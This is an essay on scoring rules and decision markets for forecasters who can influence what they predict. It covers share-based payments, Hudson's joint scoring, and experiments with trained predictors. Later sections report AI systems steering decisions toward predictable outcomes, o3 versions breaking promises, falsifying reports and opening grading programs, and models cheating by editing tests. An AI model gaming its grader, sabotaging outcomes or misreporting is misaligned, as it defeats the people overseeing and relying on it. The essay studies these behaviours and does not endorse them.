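In effect the expert buys m shares for a total price of m²/2. Apart from a constant and the scale, this is the same as the earlier rule that paid 1 + 2m × u(ω) − m². The price per share of the next small fraction equals the number of shares already bought. An expert who thinks each share is worth M on average will therefore keep buying until they have M shares, so the number they buy reveals what they believe.

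Suppose plan A is equally likely to earn 0 or 6 million, while plan B will certainly earn 2 million. With utility measured in millions, an expert who recommends A faces these payments:

| Report m | Price of the shares | Payment if A earns 0 | Payment if A earns 6 | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 16 | 4 |

For plan A, the expert does best by honestly reporting 3. In general, if the true expected utility is M, the expected payment for reporting m is M²/2 − (m − M)²/2. Honestly recommending plan B would earn only 2, so the expert prefers the plan that is better for the company.

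The company can scale these payments to suit its budget. If a point is worth $10,000, the honest expert expects $45,000 from recommending plan A, but has to pay the company $45,000 if the plan earns nothing. Few experts would accept the contract without a fixed fee to cover that loss, and even with one, a sufficiently risk-averse expert might prefer to recommend plan B because its payment is certain.

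Other price schedules work, as long as each share costs at least as much as the one before. For example, the company could give the expert one share and offer a second for 2.5. An expert who recommends plan A would buy the second share and one who recommends plan B would not, so the company would learn only whether the expected utility is above 2.5. If the company gave the expert a fixed number of shares, the expert would have a reason to choose the best plan but no financial reason to predict its value correctly.

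The formula my − m²/2 also needs a lower limit. If the company accepted negative reports, a plan expected to lose 4 million would earn its adviser 8 points, more than plan A. The adviser would in effect hold a negative number of shares and gain from the company's losses. The company can prevent this by refusing reports below zero, or by measuring utility from the worst possible result so that utility is never negative.

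### Separating the forecast from the decision

A company that wants to know more than the expected utility can try to keep the forecaster from influencing its choice of plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two experts. The first sometimes knows which plan is best, and the second knows the likely outcomes of every plan. When the first expert makes a recommendation, the company always follows it and pays that expert in proportion to the result. The company can then use the plain quadratic rule to pay the second expert for a full forecast of the chosen plan, because that forecast has no effect on the choice.

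*Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) begins with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. As Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the approach, the company asks for a forecast of every option and then chooses partly at random. It might take the option that looks better with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability with which it chose that option. On average, the forecaster gets the full score for both forecasts whichever option looks better, so they no longer have a reason to steer the company towards the more predictable one.

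However, the company must sometimes carry out a plan it thinks is worse and then multiply the forecaster's score by 100. A company choosing between two power stations is unlikely to accept that. The forecaster would also struggle to check that the company would have taken the worse option if the draw had gone the other way.

Both arrangements still pay the forecaster by an ordinary scoring rule, so they work only if the forecaster has no other influence over the result. If the second expert in the first arrangement also manages the chosen plan, they can again earn a perfect score by making failure certain. An adviser who holds shares has no such incentive, because lowering expected utility never makes the shares more profitable.

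### Several advisers and the ban on short-selling

When several experts have relevant evidence, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each report their own evidence and the plan that would be best for each combination of evidence the others might have. The company combines these reports, chooses a plan and pays every expert in shares. If the others report honestly, each expert does best by reporting honestly too.

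They also prove that an expert's payment must follow a proper decision scoring rule if, given the other experts' reports, every belief that expert could hold about the plans has at least a tiny probability. This result does not apply to two-expert arrangements like the one above, because one expert's recommendation is final.

Therefore, nobody may profit when the project does badly, which rules out short-selling. A short-seller sells shares they don't own and later pays the buyer whatever the shares turn out to be worth. Suppose a company is about to adopt a plan that everyone else values at 3, but one expert knows it is worth only 1 and a different plan is worth 4. If the expert could short the first plan at a price of 3, they would expect to earn 2 per share as long as the company adopted it, so they would have a reason to keep the better plan secret. Under the rule my − m²/2 without short-selling,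 recommending the better plan earns 8 points, while an honest forecast for the worse one earns 0.5.

The ban makes a decision market unlike an ordinary prediction market, where traders earn money by correcting an estimate in either direction. In the decision market, an expert's payment depends on the expected utility after all the evidence is in, not on how much that expert's evidence changed anyone's mind. Suppose the company expects plan A to earn 3 million. If one expert discovers that A will earn only 1 million but that a neglected plan will earn 3 million, the discovery is worth 2 million to the company. If another expert instead confirms that A will earn 3 million, the confirmation is worth nothing, yet the payment is 4.5 points in both cases.

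The company must pay the same for both discoveries because they leave it with equally good prospects. If it paid more for the dramatic discovery, an expert with the dull one could earn more by reporting the dramatic one. The company therefore has to pay even people who turn out to have nothing useful to add, much as an aligned forecasting mechanism has to pay every forecaster.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's reward in advance, based on how much the company would pay to learn what that expert knows. The company would offer more shares to an expert who often finds neglected plans than to one who usually confirms what everyone believes. It could offer nothing to an expert whose information it expects to be worthless, but that expert would then have no financial reason to report honestly.

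This leaves open how much experts should spend on acquiring information. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that never learns what information its experts could have acquired or at what cost. They look for the payment scheme that minimises the company's worst-case shortfall from the ideal arrangement.

### Asking people how well they did

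Economists face a similar problem when they ask participants in an experiment to make a choice and then say how confident they are in it. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) examines when a researcher can pay for an honest answer without changing the choice.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the participant knows that one is wrong and thinks the others are equally likely to be right. If the researcher uses the plain quadratic rule to pay for the participant's reported confidence in the chosen answer, an honest report of one third earns about 0.78 on average. Choosing the answer known to be wrong and reporting 0 earns 1. The participant then gives up a one-in-three chance of the reward for a correct answer, but still gains on average if that reward is less than two thirds of a point.

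Experiments have created such incentives. Pęski and Stewart describe one by Niederle and Vesterlund in which some participants were paid for an arithmetic task only if they had the best score in a group of four. Participants also received a bonus for guessing their own rank correctly. Anyone with little hope of winning could earn the bonus more reliably by doing badly on purpose and guessing they came last.

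For the four-answer question, Pęski and Stewart recommend a method in which the participant reports a probability r and the researcher draws a random number z between 0 and 1. When r is at least z, the participant wins a prize if their answer is right. Otherwise, they win the prize with probability z. A participant whose answer is right with probability q, and who reports r = q, wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2. This is half the truthful payment under the quadratic rule with a bonus for success, and it also rises with q.

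They show that a researcher can always ask participants for the expected payoff from their choice. The researcher can also ask how much participants expect to lose by not having made the best choice, but only if the researcher can find out afterwards what the best choice would have been. A teacher who sets a test can do that, but a company that follows a consultant's plan never sees what other plans would have earned.

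More natural questions often fail. Suppose a test repeats one question four times, with the same four possible answers, and the researcher asks how likely the participant is to get at least one right. A participant can make this certain by giving a different answer each time. Someone who wants only the highest expected score would give the most likely answer all four times. A company would have the same problem if it asked a consultant how likely profit is to exceed a target, because a plan that is more likely to exceed the target may have a lower average profit.

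### Advisers with interests of their own

Decision scoring rules and principal-aligned rules both assume that the expert cares only about the payment. Boutilier drops this assumption in a setting where a decision maker relies on the expert's forecast. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the mayor to rent it. An ordinary proper rule doesn't prevent the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain.

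If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains from the rental, the mayor can design a payment that, added to that gain, forms a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who gains $100 from the rental might be paid an ordinary score, minus $100 if the mayor rents the hall. When the mayor knows the gain only approximately, the forecaster may still have an incentive to exaggerate, but Boutilier derives limits on that incentive and on the resulting loss to the mayor.

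The decision in this example doesn't affect the weather, and the mayor can check the forecast whichever venue they choose. A company that hires a consultant has neither advantage, and it may not know about the consultant's private benefit. With points worth $10,000 each, an honest consultant expects $45,000 from recommending plan A and $20,000 from recommending plan B. A supplier who would profit from plan B could change the recommendation with a secret payment of slightly more than $25,000. The change would cost the company an expected $1 million.

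## Does stating the preferences only move the problem of specifying values?

Even without a bribe, a consultant will recommend the wrong plan if the company has misdescribed what it wants. Every aligned rule that rewards a single forecaster for accuracy contains a statement of the designer's preferences. In the consultant's case, the bonus is tied to an on-time launch, and the shares pay out according to the company's utility. A critic can object that this replaces the hard problem of stopping a forecaster from doing harm with the hard problem of saying what counts as harm.

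The objection starts from undisputed results. An aligned rule that rewards accuracy has to pay more for outcomes the designer prefers, so the designer must at least rank the outcomes. If there are three or more outcomes and the forecaster can cause any shift among them, the designer must also state their utilities.

If the designer misstates their preferences, the rule pays for harm. For example, a company might pay an engineer a bonus for shipping a product on time, then later realise that the product had a dangerous fault and should have been delayed.

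Finally, the critic argues that a designer who could state the right utilities for everything a forecaster might bring about would already have solved the hard part. This seems exaggerated for a company and its engineer, because a company can know exactly what it wants and still not know whether the product will ship. The objection is stronger for a powerful AI system. Much of the difficulty of making such a system safe is specifying what people want from it, and an aligned rule couldn't offer any protection without that specification.

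Hudson (2025) raises this objection to decision scoring rules in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Utility functions are often hard to specify, and Hudson adds that the approach can fail when the outcome changes the designer's utility function or ability to report it.

If the designer fixes the utilities in advance, they have to cover whatever the forecaster might do. For a powerful AI system, that would require much of what alignment research is still trying to achieve. If the designer instead rates the result afterwards, the forecaster can profit by influencing the rating through bribery, threats or concealment. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

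That temptation can be large for the consultant who recommended plan A and reported an expected utility of 3. If each point is worth $10,000, the consultant receives $180,000 more if the company records a profit of 6 million than if it records nothing. A manager who controls the records could offer to record the higher profit in return for a share of that money. The consultant could also recommend a reorganisation that replaces the managers who would have judged it a failure.

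### How much the designer has to state

The designer only has to rank the listed outcomes of one question. A company that buys a forecast of a launch date has to decide whether it prefers the product to launch on time or late. It doesn't have to decide how to trade profit against its employees' health, or what it would want in situations the forecast doesn't cover.

Even when there are several outcomes, the designer only needs to rank them if the forecaster can only do damage. People often agree on rankings even when they disagree about amounts. For example, managers who disagree about how much an incomplete product is worth will probably agree that it is better than no product and worse than a complete one.

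Some designers also have a usable measure of their preferences already. Companies calculate profits, pay executives according to them and employ accountants to check them. A forecasting contract based on profit has the faults of that measure, but the company already tolerates them.

Public bodies are in a weaker position. The Policy Analysis Market would have collected forecasts of political instability in eight nations. To align the payments with its preferences, the Pentagon would have had to announce which governments it wanted to survive, then pay traders more if they did. Officials might have ranked the governments easily but been unable to publish the ranking.

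These replies make the objection much less serious for a company asking a narrow question. But they hold only if the company has described the outcomes correctly and the forecaster cannot exploit whatever the description leaves out.

### Fewer incidents on paper

Suppose a company wants fewer injuries in its warehouse. It asks the safety manager for the probability that incidents will fall next year, and pays by the quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 if they do. Preferring fewer injuries is uncontroversial, but the company only sees the incident reports, which the safety manager collects. The manager could therefore earn the bonus by leaving incidents out of the reports.

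With the bonus, a manager who thinks there is a 40% chance of a real fall in incidents expects 1.16 from an honest forecast. By hiding enough reports to guarantee a recorded fall and forecasting it with full confidence, the manager can collect 2, a gain of 0.84. The same manipulation gains only 0.24 under the plain quadratic rule. The bonus therefore increases the temptation to hide incidents, but it removes the temptation to invent them, which would lose the manager 0.16 instead of gaining 0.24 as under the plain rule.

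The company's mistake is treating "recorded incidents fall" as a single outcome with a single utility, not misjudging its own values. If a real fall is worth 1 and a faked one is worth 0, the value of a recorded fall depends on whether the manager reduces incidents or fakes the record, so no fixed number would be right.

The company could hire an auditor and split a recorded fall into two outcomes, one that passes the audit and one that the audit exposes as false. Suppose the audit catches one falsification in ten, and the company assigns a utility of 1 to a recorded fall that passes and 0 to no fall. Falsifying the records then has an expected utility of 0.9 plus a tenth of the utility of exposure. To make this lower than the 0.4 expected from honest records, the company must set the utility of exposure below −5, or below −9 if the real chance of a fall is close to zero.

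Those figures are penalties large enough to make up for the nine falsified records that go undetected, so they don't measure how much the company minds discovering one. To set them, the company has to know how good its auditors are, which it can't learn by reflecting more on its values.

An accurate record can also leave out too much. An engineer might make an on-time launch certain by skipping the safety tests, and the bonus would reward that too. The company prefers an on-time launch if everything else is equal, but the engineer can change other things the company cares about. Ranking only the listed outcomes is therefore safe only if the forecaster's actions have no important effects outside the list, or if something other than the forecasting contract controls those effects.

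### Getting the values wrong

The designer can also list the right outcomes but misjudge their utilities. Suppose the company states utilities of 1 for a complete product, 0.5 for one with features missing and 0 for none, but customers dislike the incomplete version so much that its true utility is only 0.2. Under the company's aligned rule, the engineer reports an expected utility m and receives 1 + 2m × u(ω) − m².

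The engineer has an ambitious design that is equally likely to work completely or leave nothing to ship. By dropping most of the ambition, the engineer can change the probabilities from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0.02, 0.98, 0):

| | Ambitious design | Reduced design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility as stated | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| True expected utility | 0.50 | 0.216 | −0.284 |
| Expected payment, aligned rule | 1.25 | 1.26 | +0.01 |
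| Expected payment, plain quadratic rule | 0.50 | 0.96 | +0.46 |
| Expected payment, bonuses of 4, 2 and 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 | +0.50 |

The company loses more than half of what the project was worth, and the engineer earns slightly more for causing the loss. The stated ranking was correct, so a correct ranking isn't enough when the engineer can do more than cause damage. Allowing for the value of missing features to be either 0.2 or 0.5 wouldn't have helped either, because the weaker kind of alignment for uncertain preferences permits a shift that is good under one of those values.

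But the plain quadratic rule, which contains no preferences, pays the engineer 46 times as much for the same harm. The comparison is fair because payments span 2 units under both rules. Few people would redesign a product for an extra 0.01, but many more would for 0.46. In this example, using the wrong utilities still protects the company better than using none.

The size of the mistake also limits the possible damage. The company overvalued one outcome by 0.3 and got the others right. Even if a shift moved all of the probability to that outcome, it couldn't lower the true expected utility by more than 0.3 unless it also lowered the stated expected utility. In general, the limit is the gap between the errors on the most overvalued and most undervalued outcomes. If the incomplete product had really been worth 0.45, no shift that paid the engineer could have lowered the company's true expected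 utility by more than 0.05.

So a designer whose stated utilities are roughly right gets roughly the intended protection, at least under the rule that is aligned for every shift. The limit does little to protect the company with the safety manager, because its stated utility for a faked fall in incidents is 1 when the true utility is 0, and an error that large allows almost any loss.

### Whether the stake is itself a cost

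Even if the company states its preferences exactly right, it might prefer not to pay a forecaster more when things go well, because other people may rely on the forecast too. For example, a bank deciding whether to lend to the company would want to know the chance that the product ships. Under an aligned rule, the bank would get that estimate from a forecaster who earns more if the product ships.

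An engineer who cares only about the average payment still does best by being honest. But the bank can't easily check that this is all the engineer cares about, so it may discount the forecast. Similarly, a company wouldn't pay its auditor a share of reported profits, even under a contract that in theory made honesty the auditor's best choice.

A stake in the outcome also gives the forecaster a reason to work towards it, perhaps by methods the company wouldn't welcome. This is most worrying when the forecaster is very capable. Hudson describes a proposal called Oracle AI, which would restrict powerful AI systems to making predictions so that they don't pursue goals of their own. Paying such a system for good outcomes would give it an incentive to pursue them, with all the risks that come from describing those outcomes badly.

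But the usual rules also give the forecaster a stake in what happens, because it scores better when events are easier to predict. Hudson cites the extreme case, in which a system scored for accuracy has reason to prefer dead people to living ones because they are more predictable. Giving the forecaster a stake in an imperfect statement of what the designer wants seems less risky. If the forecaster can't affect the outcome, as with the weather, this stake serves no purpose and the designer may as well leave it out.

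### Why a single forecaster misleads

Hudson proposes a way to keep preferences over outcomes entirely out of the score when forecasters influence events by influencing a decision. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

As with the Covid-19 forecast that prompts social distancing, no single forecast for this patient can be right. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best, because it is the closest to 90% that doesn't trigger the care. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore leave these patients with the highest possible risk of death.

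Asking for separate forecasts with and without the extra care makes a correct answer possible, but a false one can earn a higher expected score. The predictor can honestly report a 90% chance of death without the care and falsely report an even higher chance with it. The unit then sees no reason to provide the care, so it never finds out that the second forecast was false. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor expects a score of 0.91 from the false report and 0.84 from honesty, because the outcome is more predictable when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

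Othman and Sandholm isolate the problem in an example. A company can adopt plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 25% chance. The company asks a forecaster about both, adopts the plan that looks better, and applies the logarithmic rule to the forecast for that plan. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the company adopts plan B, and the honest forecast for plan B has a higher expected score of −0.56.

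Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule can fix this when there is one forecaster and the company always adopts the plan that looks best. A rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes doesn't change the payments, so a symmetric rule can't favour success over failure. Hudson wants to keep symmetry because the designer then doesn't have to state preferences over all the outcomes.

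Symmetry seems to help little in the intensive care unit, because a hospital can easily state that it prefers survival. If the unit added a bonus of 1 for survival, the predictor's expected score would be 1.01 without the extra care and 1.64 with it, so the predictor would do best by reporting honestly. Symmetry becomes valuable when there are many outcomes and the designer can't put a reliable number on each.

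### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters about every plan and pay each of them for doing better than the others. If there are n forecasters and the company adopts some plan, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(rᵢ, ω) − [sum of s(rⱼ, ω) over all other forecasters j] ÷ (n − 1)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic or logarithmic one, and each r is a forecast for the adopted plan. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

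With two forecasters, the quadratic rule and a true probability of p, the first forecaster's expected payment is

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

which is the other forecaster's squared error minus their own. The truthful payment G(p) is part of both scores and cancels out. If both are honest, each expects zero whether the company adopts a predictable plan or an unpredictable one, so neither has a reason to steer it.

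The company also needs a way to choose when the forecasts differ. In Hudson's main theorem, the company believes the forecast it likes best for each plan, then adopts the plan that looks best. The theorem assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities for every plan. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own reports. In every equilibrium, the company adopts the plan it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that plan.

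The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster can never expect to earn less than zero, because nobody else's forecast can be better than the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, everyone must expect to earn exactly zero in equilibrium. The remaining step is to show that any lie that misled the company would let somebody expect to earn more than zero.

Suppose both forecasters claim that plan B has a 60% chance, so the company adopts it. If either switched to the honest 25%, the company would still believe the other and adopt plan B, and the one who switched would expect to earn 0.35², or about 0.12. Now suppose both claim that plan A has only a 20% chance, and the company again adopts plan B. If either switched to the honest 50%, the company would adopt plan A, and the one who switched would expect to earn 0.3², or 0.09. So neither lie can be part of an equilibrium.

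Always believing the more favourable forecast may seem naive, and a company that received conflicting forecasts might not stick to that rule. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the company can average the forecasts instead if its preferences meet a standard condition, as every expected-utility maximiser's do. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best plan. The company can also pick one forecaster at random and believe only that one.

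Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this. The designer can only add an amount that depends on the other forecasters' reports, which a forecaster can't influence. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so a designer who wants them has to build them in.

The forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about rejected plans, although if one of them told a large enough lie, the others could profit from it. A company that wants accurate forecasts for other plans too can choose at random among those it finds acceptable. This improves on the randomisation that Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed, because the company never risks carrying out a plan it considers terrible. It can also search a long list by repeatedly halving it and asking how things would turn out if it chose from each half. Ten such comparisons are enough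 for about a thousand plans.

The mechanism also costs the company nothing beyond whatever fixed fee it takes to get the forecasters to participate, because they pay each other.

### Where the preferences go

The company still uses its preferences when it compares the forecasts and chooses a plan. Hudson's mechanism moves them from the payment formula to this decision, so a company that sees a forecast of (0.02, 0.98, 0) can ask whether customers will want the incomplete product before it commits. If it has already written 0.5 into a contract, the engineer may have redesigned the product before anyone asks. The preferences can also be of almost any consistent kind. For example, the company might refuse any plan with more than a 1% chance of bankruptcy, however profitable it is on average.

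The disadvantage is that comparing forecasts can be harder than rating a result. A company that pays its adviser in shares only has to measure the outcome that happened. Under joint scoring, it must compare lists of probabilities for many possible outcomes, including many that will never happen. Managers could do this with three outcomes, but with thousands they would need help reading the forecasts, and whoever summarised them would gain influence over the choice.

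Both methods require judgement. Rating the result afterwards exposes the company to bribery and falsified records, while comparing forecasts beforehand exposes it to its own mistakes about long lists of possibilities. Joint scoring is still somewhat vulnerable to falsified records, because somebody has to decide which outcome occurred before anyone can score the forecasts.

### Forecasters who disagree or interfere

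Hudson's theorem requires all the forecasters to have the same beliefs. Suppose the company averages two forecasts. Both forecasters know that plan A has a 50% chance of success. Plan B has a 25% chance. The first forecaster knows this, but the second believes the chance is 60%. If both report what they believe, the averages are 50% for plan A and 42.5% for plan B, so the company adopts plan A, and both forecasters expect zero.

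The first forecaster can do better by claiming that plan A has only a 34% chance. The average forecast for plan A then falls to 42%, so the company adopts plan B, and the first forecaster expects to earn about 0.12 from the colleague's mistake. This is the same lie as in Othman and Sandholm's example, and again nobody tests it. If the company used the more favourable forecast instead of the average, it would adopt plan B without any lie, and the forecaster who knew better would have no reason to stop it.

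Using two copies of the same AI model might keep their beliefs close, and Hudson considers differences in information less worrying in that case. But the theorem treats the other forecaster's report as fixed, whereas a model might take into account that its copy will probably give the same answer. Its expected payment is then zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest.

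The other limit, which matters more for the problem that principal-aligned rules address, is that forecasters in Hudson's setup influence the world only through the company's choice of plan. Suppose everyone thinks the company's favourite plan has a 90% chance of success, and one of the two forecasters is an engineer who will work on it. The engineer reports 0, the colleague reports 0.9, and the company believes the more favourable forecast and goes ahead. The engineer then sabotages the project and collects 0.81 from the colleague.

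A saboteur earns the same amount in a quadratic prediction market whose old estimate was 0.9, because the colleague's report plays the same role as that estimate. If the colleague had known about the planned sabotage, both would have reported 0 and neither would have gained. Joint scoring thus removes the reward for influence that every forecaster can foresee but keeps the reward for secret influence. The company could deter the engineer with a large enough bonus for success, but the payment would then depend on the company's preferences again.

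### A small experiment with trained predictors

Hudson also tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment. Each case had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences read the predictions and was more likely to choose actions that looked better.

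Hudson trained the predictors with the logarithmic rule and deliberately let the training account for how a prediction would change the decision. One group received no further treatment. In another, each predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In a third, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different predictions, which competed.

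Without competition, the predictors became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they had learned to steer the decision towards actions that were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, while the decision maker's utility levelled off. With either form of competition, both kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. Having a predictor compete against an identical copy worked about as well as training in which predictions couldn't affect the decision. Competition between slightly different predictors worked faster and left the decision maker better off. Changing the scoring rule, the number of competitors or the way of combining predictions made no major difference.

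The experiments show that predictors trained in the ordinary way can respond to the incentives in the theory. They also suggest that small differences between predictions do no harm and may help. But the simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, which makes honesty easier to encourage than when it always picks the action that looks best. The predictors also couldn't do anything except predict, so the experiments didn't test for sabotage.

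### Whether trained AI systems respond to the payment

The theory assumes a forecaster who chooses whatever maximises the expected payment. That is a reasonable approximation for an engineer who wants money, but developers use an AI system's score to adjust the system during training, not to pay it. This training might simply produce a system that predicts well and never tries to influence anything.

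Hudson lists several ways an AI system could start to influence outcomes anyway. It might compare possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems with the best records, including those whose predictions happened to change events. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect what it predicts.

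*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

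To test whether a model sides with its grader, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. They did this rather than tell the model what the grader wants, because a capable model may suspect a trick. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership the opposite. In another copy's documents, the two preferences were reversed. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

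The opposing preference is essential to the design. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help its users might have followed the documents too, assuming users would want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the latest version of the model tended to side with the grader more than the earliest did. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

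The researchers then turned to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish the work without it. The share of cases in which it broke the promise depended on the documents:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
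| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also showed a large gap in a task where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, while the early version showed only a small one. This task resembles the situation of the safety manager with the incident reports.

The method gave plausible results on models with a known history. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of the first model and 86 for the version that cheated. For the second model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

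These results make the theory's central assumption more realistic for heavily trained models. If a model's honesty depends this much on what it has learned about the grader, the choice of scoring rule could plausibly affect how the model influences the events it forecasts. A developer who lets such a model both edit a program and predict whether it will work has reason to worry about a rule that rewards the model for making failure certain.

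They also suggest that an aligned formula might not be enough. The model responded to the documents' description of the grader, so a designer can't assume that it will respond to the formula itself. In tests designed to reveal the behaviour, versions of o3 looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of cases. A rule that makes sabotage unprofitable doesn't stop a model from changing the recorded outcome or the score.

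*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same team, includes a simple example of this attention to the grader. When a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Further training on invented documents may also have changed more than the model's information about the grader. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

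Højmark and colleagues also didn't test forecasting, so it is still unknown whether a model would damage a project to improve its forecast score. Researchers could adapt their method to find out, by training one copy of a model on documents describing the plain quadratic rule and another on documents describing the rule with a bonus for success. They could then ask each copy to forecast whether a program will pass its tests, while giving it the means to break the program.

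### What remains for the designer

The objection is weakest where the forecaster's influence is narrow. If an engineer forecasting a launch can only delay it, the aligned rule only requires the company to decide whether launching on time is better than launching late, which it had to decide before it planned the launch. Even where the company needs to specify actual utilities, moderate errors in them lead to limited losses.

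Joint scoring moves the problem of specifying values. The company can leave its preferences out of the payment, but it must then apply them to the forecasts, and its forecasters must share the same information and be unable to interfere secretly. An engineer who can leave a fault in the build can interfere secretly, so joint scoring can't replace an aligned rule in the case that Shi and colleagues set out to solve.

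Under either approach, the designer must still decide what counts as an outcome and make sure that the record of it is true. An ordinary scoring rule needs this too, but mistakes do more harm when the payment encourages the forecaster to bring about a particular result, and more still as the forecaster's abilities grow. A warehouse manager can discard some paperwork, but an AI system with access to a company's computers might be able to change the incident reports, the audit and employees' complaints about both.
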